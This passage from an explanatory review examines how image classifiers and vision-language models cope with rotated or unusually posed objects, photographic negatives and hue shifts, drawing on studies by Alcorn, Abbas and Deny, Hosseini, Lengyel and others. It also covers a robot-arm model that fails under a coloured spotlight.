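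Random search was enough to find errors. Finding a pose that produced one particular wrong label was harder, so Alcorn and colleagues also tried gradient search. They changed each parameter slightly, rendered the object again to estimate the slope, and moved in the best direction. This reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. Engstrom and colleagues had found gradient search worse than ten random tries, but their search started from a random setting and often got stuck. Alcorn and colleagues started from the most promising of 300 random poses, which probably helped.

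### What the 97% figure measures

Sampling poses uniformly produces many pictures that people might also fail to recognise. The camera was 4, 6 or 8 units from the object in the ordinary views, but in the random poses the object could be anywhere in a range 28 units deep. If the camera was at the near end of this range, 20/28 = 71% of the random poses put the object farther away than any ordinary view did, and an object at the far end appeared only two sevenths as wide as in the most distant ordinary view. If the camera was farther back, these objects appeared even smaller. Other poses put the object so near the camera, or so near the edge of the frame, that part of it was cut off.

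Inception-v3's correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera, so distance clearly contributed to the 97% error rate. But distance can't explain all the errors, because even if every correct answer came from the nearest 29% of the range, accuracy there would be only about 11% (3.09%/0.286). Inception-v3 was also far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. Since balls also look smaller with distance, the higher accuracy on them suggests that rotation caused many of the other errors.

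In another experiment, Alcorn and colleagues tested the six parameters separately. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, then changed one parameter at a time to 100 random values. The table shows how often these changes caused an error and the typical size of the smallest change that did.

| Parameter changed | Changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
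|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

In these tests the object started at a size and position where the network could recognise it, but a random rotation about a single axis still caused an error at least two thirds of the time.

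The angles in the last column are medians, taken first over the starting poses and then over the objects, although the paper describes them as the smallest that can fool the network. Many poses failed after smaller rotations. The 100 random values were also about 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the search could easily have missed some small failing angles.

However, the starting poses were the few random ones that the network happened to get right, and many were probably surrounded by poses it got wrong. Predictions are much more stable for upright objects. When a later group turned upright objects by up to 10 degrees, five newer networks still got between 91% and 100% right.

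### Other networks and other objects

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether other networks failed on the same poses. For each object, they chose 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet and ResNet-50, which were also trained on ImageNet, had median error rates of 99.9% and 99.4% on these poses. YOLOv3, which locates and labels objects in a scene, was trained on a different collection of photographs. It misclassified 75.5% of the poses of the 13 objects for which it had a category.

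The first two figures are close to what one would expect even if the networks did not share the same weak spots. In a separate test, AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses of these objects, so it would have failed on nearly any set of poses. The networks also often gave different wrong labels, with only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's having the same label as Inception-v3's.

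The group then added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data. The network's error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other 3D models from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognize particular objects in unusual poses, and this helped little with other objects of the same class.

The experiment used only one 3D model per class, so it doesn't show that such training can't work. A network trained on a single bus can't learn which features of the underside are common to buses. Alcorn and colleagues accept that many more models might help, but they expected networks with built-in 3D information to help more. They also describe classifying an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task, which is a good reason not to treat the 97% as a failure rate for recognisable pictures.

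### The same objects at a fixed distance

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) avoided the problem of tiny objects by keeping each object at one size. They rotated each object around one axis at a time. They rendered 17 objects against two photographs of suitable surroundings and a plain background. For 38 networks, they compared accuracy within 10 degrees of upright with accuracy at all other angles.

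Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, averaging 29.5. The size of the drop depended little on whether a network was convolutional, a transformer or trained on images with captions, but it did depend on the amount of training data. The network with the smallest drop was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained on 300 million images, including rotated and sheared copies. A smaller network trained in the same way on the same images did no better than many trained on far fewer, so a network also has to be large enough to benefit from the data. SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion images without rotated or sheared copies, didn't beat EfficientNet-L2.

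All the networks did worst when the object was rotated 90 degrees in depth. EfficientNet-L2 labelled a tank at 90 degrees as a shield, and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine. Some of its errors were more understandable, such as confusing a hammerhead with another kind of shark when the hammer-shaped head was out of sight, which a person would probably do too.

Backgrounds affected strong and weak networks in opposite ways. Abbas and Deny rotated objects in the image plane, either alone or together with the background. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, so part of their accuracy came from recognising the scene. The best networks did better when the background rotated with the object. They also did better on unusual poses when there was no background. They seem to rely more on the object and to lose accuracy when it doesn't fit its surroundings.

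Abbas and Deny also combined rotation about all three axes with changes of size. Accuracy then fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points compared with ordinary views, and the best network got 75% right. A simple rule predicted most of the results:

P(correct when rotated and resized) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when resized).

A network with 80% accuracy on rotated objects and 70% on resized ones should get 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% right when objects are both rotated and resized. This multiplication rule helps to explain why Alcorn and colleagues' figure was so low. They changed all six parameters at once, and the product of several moderate success rates is small.

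The gap was much smaller for real photographs. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 pictures, from ten classes, in Common Objects in 3D, a collection of pictures that people took while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on the same classes in the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected. Four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

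Someone who films a chair while walking around it will record its back but seldom its underside. The 5.2-point drop therefore reflects ordinary changes of viewpoint and doesn't show how accuracy changes when the chair has fallen over. It is only a rough estimate, because the two collections differ in more than pose. For most household or office applications, 5.2 points is still a more useful figure than 97%, but a car's vision system also has to handle overturned vehicles.

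### People on the same test

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that a person would have avoided many of the networks' errors. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this on 24 people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, each upright and in up to two unusual poses, one in which EfficientNet-L2 had recognised the object and one in which it hadn't. For each picture, people and networks had to choose between the right name and a wrong one that EfficientNet-L2 had scored highly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

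Half of the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern followed immediately to interrupt the brain's processing of the image. Afterwards, everyone saw the same pictures again with no time limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The five image classifiers are SWAG, ConvNeXt and three transformers, and the models listed below them accept both images and text.

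| Who or what chose the name | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

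With enough time, people recognised the objects equally well in any pose, so the pictures contained enough information to identify them. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 30 points when the poses were unusual.

The choice of pictures exaggerates this difference. EfficientNet-L2 had failed on 45 of the 96 unusual poses, although by the group's estimate it fails on only about 14.5% of random ones, and networks tend to find the same poses difficult. The classifiers averaged 54.2% on the poses that it had missed and 80.0% on the others. Weighting these by how often each kind occurs gives

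0.145 × 54.2 + 0.855 × 80.0 = 76.3%,

which is a rough estimate of how the classifiers would do on random poses. People still have an advantage of more than 20 points.

Cutting the viewing time from 150 to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by 8 points on upright objects and by 19 points on those in unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs the extra time to gather more evidence from the image or to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. An ordinary classifier passes each image through its layers once and can't spend longer on a difficult one. People improved further with no time limit, but this result is harder to interpret because they were seeing the pictures for the second time and had the two names in front of them from the start.

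People at 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues corrected for the agreement that would occur by chance. If two observers have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the images. When the share that they actually have in common is c, their error consistency is

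κ = (c − e)/(1 − e).

For two observers who are each right 70% of the time, e is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If they are both right or both wrong on 79% of the images, κ is 0.21/0.42 = 0.5. The classifiers were significantly more consistent with one another than with people. All of them labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. All the classifiers also identified a jellyfish that most people failed to recognise.

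Gemini 1.5 was the only model whose results came close to those of people who had no time limit. It also did almost as well on the poses that EfficientNet-L2 had missed as on the others. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a model given the two names with the picture can check which one fits, as a person can. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models received the names too and did no better than the classifiers. Different training data is another possibility. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, perhaps partly because the group counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.

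These models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. More recently, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested seven image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into numbers for other programs to use. The task was to mark which pixels belong to an object. The researchers supplied labelled pictures from certain camera angles and tested the encoders on pictures from other angles. All seven did worse when the labelled pictures came from one angle instead of four. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was affected least. The overlap between the areas it marked and the true ones fell only from 0.81 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, while the overlap for the encoder TIPS fell from 0.67 to 0.46.

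### Judging a rotation is a different task

Two studies from 2026 tested newer vision-language models on rotated objects, with questions about the rotation rather than the object's name. A perfectly invariant representation would be ideal for naming a cup but useless for judging whether it has turned, because an upright cup and one on its side would have the same representation. Judging rotation requires something closer to equivariance.

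*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. In half the pairs it could, and in the rest the second image was a rotated copy of something else, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 99.5% of pairs of photographs but only 75.6% of pairs of handwritten characters from 50 scripts.

The two scores aren't fully comparable. The researchers rotated the photographs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees. More importantly, a model can get the photographs right without comparing shapes. If one shows a dog and the other a guitar, the difference in content is enough to rule out a rotation. Two unfamiliar characters don't differ in this way, so the model has to compare their strokes.

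The gap between naming objects and judging whether they had been rotated was clearest in Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model with public weights. It named the object correctly for every pair of photographs, choosing from seven names, but scored 50.3% on the rotation question because it nearly always answered "no". This shows that a model can identify an object without being able to report that it has turned. The naming question included both images, one of them upright, so the result doesn't show that the model can recognise a turned object shown alone.

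Some of the errors seem to have come from how the models interpreted the question. On Malayalam characters, GPT-5.2 at first accepted only 34% of the genuine rotations. After the researchers added two worked examples to the instructions, it accepted 85% and still rejected 91% of the false pairs, down from 94%, so it could evidently have recognised many of the rotations it had missed.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* covers only rotation in the plane of the image. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested rotation in depth, using photographs of 73 products on a turntable. GPT-5.4, the strongest of their 12 models, was 97.9% accurate at detecting whether an object had turned, but only 53.1% accurate at classifying the rotation as small, medium or large. People were 88.9% accurate at this second task, and guessing would give 33.3%.

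When the group asked three open models to choose the exact angle from a list, over 90% of the answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The models favoured the same three angles even without any pictures, so this preference largely didn't come from the pictures. The models still encoded some information about the angle, because a simple classifier trained on their internal activations estimated the approximate angle better than their answers did.

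### Right on every attempt

The naming tests above mostly count single answers, but a model that recognises an overturned bus once may fail on the next attempt or on a slightly different picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, published 24 November 2026) tests this kind of reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It covers much more recent models than the naming tests do, although it doesn't test pose.

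The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. This resembles worst-case accuracy, except that the variants can have different correct answers, so a model isn't supposed to give the same output for all of them.

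Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got full credit for only 85.8% of the families. The table gives the scores Faisal reports for three of the models.

| Model | Families with all 16 answers correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |

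GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of all 18, and it still led in Rojas's 4 December report, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026).

Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. If each of the 16 answers had the same independent chance of being right, it would get full credit for

0.978¹⁶ = 0.70,

or 70% of the families. It actually managed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in certain families, just as the errors that Engstrom and colleagues found were concentrated on certain images. The best five models also solved every family when given several attempts. They were capable of answering these questions but didn't do so every time.

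Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with these than with text problems. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved counting objects. About 58% of the questions include an image, so visual errors would have been common even if images were no harder than text.

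Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models, among them GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. As with the poses that had fooled EfficientNet-L2, this selection makes the failure rate higher than it would be on everyday questions. Faisal puts the human raters' average score at 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the best models. The models' average of 85.8% isn't comparable with the raters' score, because models had to answer correctly 16 times and raters only once.

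## Negative images and changed hues

Recolouring an object changes only its pixel values and leaves its outline in place, whereas shifting, resizing or turning it moves the outline to different pixels. Unlike position, colour sometimes helps to identify an object, so a classifier that ignores colour can be as faulty as one that depends on it too much.

### Swapping light and dark

One drastic way to recolour an image is to turn it into a photographic negative. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every value x becomes 1 − x. In a colour image, this change applies to each pixel's red, green and blue values.

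Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained small convolutional networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Ten people also sorted traffic signs into the 43 kinds, with an example of each in front of them, without being told that some of the signs would be negatives. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

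| Images | Classifier | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Network | 99.2 | 34.7 |
| MNIST digits | Network also trained on shifted and reflected digits | 99.3 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shallowest of five networks | 78.2 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deepest of five networks | 84.0 | 47.9 |
| Traffic signs, colour | Network | 98.5 | 12.7 |
| Traffic signs, grey | Network | 98.1 | 12.3 |
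| Traffic signs, colour | People | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Traffic signs, grey | People | 98.0 | 96.4 |

The negative of a grey sign swaps its light and dark areas without adding new colours. The network did as badly on these negatives as on the coloured ones (guessing would give about 4% accuracy), so reversing the brightness is enough to cause the failure.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better results on CIFAR-10 to the variety of its photographs. Birds, for example, come in many colours, so a network has to learn to recognise both light and dark ones. MNIST digits are always light on a dark background, and traffic signs of one kind look much alike.

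A small filter shows how a reversal can mislead a network. The weights −1, 1 respond where an image goes from dark to light. Here are their responses to a light stroke and to its negative, before and after a ReLU:

- 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, then 0, 1, 0, 0, 0
- 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, then 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

In the negative, every response of the filter changes sign. After the ReLU, the filter marks the left side of the stroke in the original and the right side in the negative, so later layers receive the edge in the wrong place. A network could combine this filter with its opposite (1, −1) and treat the two outputs alike, but training on digits that are always light on dark does not require it to learn this.

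Data augmentation made the problem worse. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and reflected digits to the training set, accuracy on negatives fell from 34.7% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. They attribute the drop to the network fitting the training distribution more closely. The added digits varied in position and orientation but were all still light on dark, so the network had even more examples in which it could safely rely on that contrast. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against others.

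Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the first layer was partly to blame. An ordinary filter in that layer adds up weighted red, green and blue values, so it tends to respond to an edge only in certain colours. They replaced these filters with units that compute

o = Σ_c α_c |w · (p_c − p̄_c)| + b.

Here p_c is a patch of the image in colour channel c, p̄_c is its average value, and w is an edge filter that all three channels share. Each α_c is a positive weight and b is the bias. In a negative, the bracket becomes

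(1 − p_c) − (1 − p̄_c) = −(p_c − p̄_c),

and taking the absolute value removes the minus sign. The unit therefore gives exactly the same output for a patch and its negative. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column is for images with randomly changed colours.

| Network | Ordinary | Negative | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
| VGG with edge units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
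| VGG trained on randomly recoloured images | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |

The edge units removed nearly all of the drop in accuracy on negatives. They lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about five points, because they respond to differences within a patch and do not pass on its colour. Training on recoloured images worked better than the edge units for random colours but much less well for negatives, which were not in the training set.

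Standard networks learn some edge detectors that work across colours. In a trained VGG-16, the best unit in the second layer distinguished edges of arbitrary colours from random noise only 63% of the time. In the third layer, the best unit for each orientation did so at least 87% of the time. Le and Kayal therefore describe the mixing of edges with colours as only a partial explanation for the failures.

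### Whether negatives are a fair test

The negatives test whether a network that scores 98.5% has learned to recognise traffic signs by their shapes and symbols. They still contain that information, since people used it to get 97.3% right. The 12.7% figure doesn't measure how often a car would misread a sign, because signs don't appear as negatives on real roads.

The people had some advantages over the network, which had to classify each sign in a single pass through its layers. With examples of all 43 signs in view, they could notice that the colours were wrong and look for another clue, such as the eight-sided shape that only one sign has.

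Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, acknowledge that people, too, find negatives harder to recognise than images with shifted colours, and cite research on faces. Hosseini and colleagues also caution that a negative might not keep its correct label in a dataset like ImageNet, which has many closely related classes.

A milder change of colour avoids much of this objection. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) compared the distribution of pixel values before and after several changes, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. On STL-10, negatives scored 0.3, images with swapped colour channels 0.1, and grey images 0.06.

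### Turning every colour by the same angle

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. A pixel's red, green and blue values can serve as coordinates in three-dimensional space. Greys have three equal values, so they lie on a line from black to white. A hue rotation turns all the other colours around this line.

At 120 degrees, the rotation only makes the three values change places:

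(R, G, B) → (B, R, G).

Rotating the hue by 120 degrees turns orange (1, 0.5, 0) into a bluish green (0, 1, 0.5). A second rotation gives violet (0.5, 0, 1), and a third brings back the orange. A grey pixel such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) does not change.

Hue rotation can also change how light an object looks. A common conversion to greyscale uses roughly 0.3R + 0.59G + 0.11B, which gives pure green a value of 0.59 and pure blue a value of 0.11. Changing a leaf from green to blue therefore makes it much darker in greyscale. As a result, rotating the hue of the original photographs can reduce a network's accuracy even if it receives only greyscale images.

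Hosseini and Poovendran searched for colour changes that would fool a network. They shifted the hue of every pixel in an image by the same random angle, and the saturation, or vividness, by the same random amount. They left the largest of each pixel's three colour values unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 combinations per image, starting with changes to hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes to saturation, so that they would find the more natural-looking failures first.

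A search over changes in hue and saturation cut VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, a random hue rotation with no change in saturation, made the network misclassify more than 14% of the images. The search did far more damage than this single random change, as was also the case with small rotations and shifts. By its last tries, the search could turn an image grey or make its colours garish, so some of the failures may involve quite unnatural pictures.

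A network trained to resist pixel noise did no better, its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training VGG16 on recoloured images helped much more. Its accuracy after the search was 69.1%, although it scored only 89.9% on ordinary images.

Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that the objects remained recognisable, while van Dyck and Gruber (2020) measured human performance on a different colour change. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, they taught 65 people and three ImageNet networks to sort pictures of seven kinds of monkey, ape and lemur. On pictures in natural colours, people typically scored 86% and the networks scored between 76% and 81%. On new pictures overlaid with red, green or blue, people typically scored 81%, while GoogLeNet scored 52%, AlexNet 38% and ResNet-50 24%. There were only 21 recoloured pictures, so each counted for almost five percentage points, but the gap between people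 and networks was much larger. A coloured overlay differs from a hue rotation because it tints everything towards one colour.

### When colour is evidence

In the first section's example of ripe and unripe tomatoes, colour helps to define the class, so invariance to it is a defect. Invariance to position doesn't cause this problem, because moving a tomato across the frame doesn't change how likely it is to be ripe.

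To find out how much networks use colour, Singh and colleagues trained them on normally coloured images and tested them on three versions of each test image: one with its normal colours, one in grey, which removes the colour information, and one with its colour channels swapped, which makes that information misleading. The swap turned strawberries blue and is equivalent to rotating the hue by 120 degrees in the opposite direction to the example above.

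A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 102 kinds of flower reached 92.0% accuracy with normal colours, 16.9% in grey and 9.7% with wrong colours. On STL-10, which has only ten classes, including aeroplanes and ships, the figures were 70.3%, 64.1% and 52.5%. In studies that Singh and colleagues cite, people likewise name normally coloured objects fastest and wrongly coloured ones slowest, and colour helps them more with fruit than with manufactured objects. The differences were much larger for the networks. Four convolutional designs gave similar results on each dataset, so the dependence on colour seems to come more from the task than from the architecture.

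A large drop in accuracy on grey images shows that a network relied on colour, but another network might do just as well without colour. Singh and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 in ways that discouraged it from using colour. The table compares the results, in per cent, for flowers and for 200 species of bird.

| Training | Flowers, normal | Flowers, grey | Flowers, wrong colours | Birds, normal | Birds, grey | Birds, wrong colours |
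|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Pretrained, then random colour changes | 97.5 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 38.9 | 34.1 |
| Pretrained, then colour changes and swapped channels, then normal images | 97.2 | 85.4 | 96.2 | 71.5 | 45.4 | 69.9 |

Training the flower network to depend much less on colour hardly affected its accuracy on normal flowers. Evidently it could identify most of them by other features, and it had relied on colour partly because its earlier training did not discourage this. For birds, the strongest training of this kind lowered accuracy on normal images by almost six points, which suggests that colour provides information about species that the network could not easily get from other features.

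The last row also shows that the network, which had trained on swapped channels, did better on wrongly coloured flowers than on grey ones, so the invariance it learned was specific to the kind of change it had trained on.

### Sharing filters across hues

A network can use colour without having to relearn each shape in every colour. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, designed a layer that is equivariant to hue. The layer is a form of group convolution, which researchers first developed for shifts, reflections and rotations.

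A filter in the first layer has a red, a green and a blue weight at each position. The new layer makes three copies of the filter, with hues 120 degrees apart, and applies all of them to the image. Take a filter one pixel wide with the weights (1, 0, 0), which responds to red. Its copies have the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For an orange pixel and the same pixel after a 120-degree turn, the three responses are:

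- orange (1, 0.5, 0) gives 1, 0.5, 0
- bluish green (0, 1, 0.5) gives 0, 1, 0.5

The responses are the same but have moved along one place, with the last going round to the front. In general, write f for a pixel, ψ for the filter's weights and H for a 120-degree rotation. The copy numbered k has the weights Hᵏψ, and

Hf · Hᵏψ = f · Hᵏ⁻¹ψ,

because turning the pixel and the weights together doesn't change their product. Later layers preserve the pattern by reusing each filter with its weights for the three hues in all three cyclic orders. If the network learns a petal shape from red flowers, it can therefore recognise the same shape in blue ones, and the order of the responses still indicates the colour.

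Taking the largest of the three responses discards their order and makes the network invariant to 120-degree hue rotations. If the network does this only in a late layer, earlier layers can still use combinations of colours, such as a purple petal against a green leaf. Recolouring only the petal can then change the network's output, even though rotating every hue in the picture by 120 degrees does not.

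An experiment with coloured digits shows the difference between equivariance and invariance. The network had to identify both the digit and its colour (red, green or blue), which made 30 classes. Some combinations were rare in training, but all were equally common in testing. A standard network scored 71.6% and the equivariant one scored 91.4%, with the largest gains on the rare combinations. A version that took the maximum over hues scored 29.4%. It could not have scored much above 33.3%, because it could not distinguish the three colours.

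In a second experiment, the network only had to identify the digit, and each digit had its own typical hue. The ten typical hues were 36 degrees apart, and the hue of each image varied randomly around the one for its digit. The equivariant network always beat the standard one. Once the standard deviation of the hues reached 48 degrees, the invariant version beat both, because colour no longer helped to identify the digit.

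For photographs, Lengyel and colleagues built the layer into ResNets and took the maximum over hues at or before the end of the network. The table gives their results, in per cent, for the 102 kinds of flower. The second column of results is an average over hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees. Colour jitter means random colour changes during training.

| ResNet-18 version | Normal colours | Average over hue shifts |
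|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.8 | 13.4 |
| Colour-equivariant | 68.2 | 33.3 |
| Standard, with jitter | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| Colour-equivariant, with jitter | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Colour-invariant input layer, with jitter | 75.1 | 75.7 |

Without jitter, the equivariant network did well at hue shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees and much worse in between. Jitter alone was far more effective against hue shifts than the equivariant layer alone. Combining the two worked better than either, and raised accuracy on flowers in their normal colours by 7 percentage points over the standard network.

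The last row comes from an earlier design that removes colour information at the start. This design slightly outperformed the equivariant network on flowers, so these results don't show that keeping colour was necessary for that dataset. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, however, it reached only 77.5%, compared with 93.5% for the equivariant network, when both used jitter.

The layer is exact only for turns of 120 degrees. A 60-degree turn of pure red, (1, 0, 0), gives

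(2/3, 2/3, −1/3),

and no pixel can have a negative value. If a program replaces the −1/3 with zero and then turns the colour back by 60 degrees, the result is about (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), not the original red.

Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, solved this by rotating the image's hue instead of the filter's, in a colour system that stores hue as an angle. With four hues, this made the equivariance error more than a thousand times smaller. The classification error rate on photographs of cars fell from 25.4% with a standard ResNet to 20.4%, but on STL-10 it rose from 18.6% to 20.7%.

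Yang and colleagues also made networks equivariant to saturation and tested them on images of tissue samples, whose colours vary because hospitals prepare and photograph them differently. On images from a hospital absent from the training data, a standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 16.1% for the saturation-equivariant version and 28.8% for a version with Lengyel and colleagues' layer, which covers only hue.

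### Learning from a camera that records no colour

A network may also become less dependent on colour by learning from another network trained without it. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) used a teacher network trained on data from an event camera. Each pixel in an event camera records only changes in brightness, so the data consist mostly of moving edges. The training data were recorded by pointing the camera at ImageNet photographs on a monitor, so each recording had a matching colour photograph.

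The student was a ResNet-34 trained on the colour photographs. It learned partly from the correct labels and partly by imitating the probabilities the teacher assigned to each class (distillation). For comparison, Kihara and colleagues also trained students with different teachers, and networks by other methods. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The hue column is an average over ten hue angles 36 degrees apart, including the unaltered image. Kihara and colleagues plotted hue curves for nine models, but gave no average for the student with a greyscale teacher. The nine did not include the edge-drawing student.

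| Training | Normal colours | Average over hues | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| Labels and greyscale teacher | 74.6 | – | 69.5 |
| Labels and teacher trained on edge drawings | 71.1 | 66.1 | 65.1 |
| Training against pixel-noise attacks | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
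| Photographs plus copies in painting styles | 72.2 | 62.3 | 62.5 |

Hue rotation lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 13 points on average, excluding the unaltered image, and the event-camera student's by about 5. The student that learned only from the teacher lost about one point, but its accuracy was so low to begin with that the smaller drop is no advantage.

The event-camera student was 4.2 points less accurate than the standard network on normal photographs and 2.2 points more accurate on greyscale ones. On a mixture of the two, it would therefore be more accurate overall only if more than about two thirds of the images were greyscale. With hue-rotated images instead of greyscale ones, the threshold is about half.

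An event camera doesn't seem necessary for this kind of robustness. The student with a greyscale teacher did better on normal and greyscale images, and the one with the edge-drawing teacher did better in all three columns. Kihara and colleagues accept that other teachers can produce each benefit separately. They argue for event data because, among the six kinds of training they compared most fully, only the event-camera student also improved on shape recognition, resistance to fine-grained noise and transfer to new tasks.

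The students with greyscale and black-and-white teachers were more stable under hue rotation than the standard network, but no more stable than the event-camera student. One possible reason the hue curves don't simply follow the greyscale results is that rotating the hue also changes which parts of a picture look light or dark, while converting it to greyscale does not.

Adding copies of the training images in painting styles made a network rely more on shape but hardly changed its average accuracy across hues. After training against pixel-noise attacks, hue rotation did more harm, lowering accuracy by about 17 points on average. Kihara and colleagues suggest that such training makes a network rely less on fine texture and therefore more on colour.

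The advantage of event data was also smaller with a longer and more elaborate training procedure. The standard network then reached 64.0% on hue-rotated images and the event-camera student 65.8%, while the standard network's lead on normal images grew to about five points.

### A robot that could not tell red from blue

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, July 2026) shows what can happen when a model learns to ignore colour and then needs it. The study tested models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, one of these models, SmolVLA, had success rates of 58% to 89%, depending on the set of tasks, but a spotlight with carefully chosen colour, brightness and position reduced them to zero.

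The usual remedy is augmentation, so the group trained another copy of the model on images with large random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. On one set of tasks, this copy succeeded 79.4% of the time in normal light and 78.8% under the spotlight. It also succeeded 80.1% of the time on greyscale images, where the original model failed every time. The new copy had apparently stopped using colour, which the simulated tasks rarely required.

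Watanabe and colleagues then gave a real robot two tasks. In the first, it had to put a red ball in a bin, with no other ball present. In the second, it had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. They also tried a version of the augmentation that varied everything except hue. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 40 attempts at the first task and 80 at the second.

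| Augmentation | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| All properties, including hue | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| All properties except hue | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |

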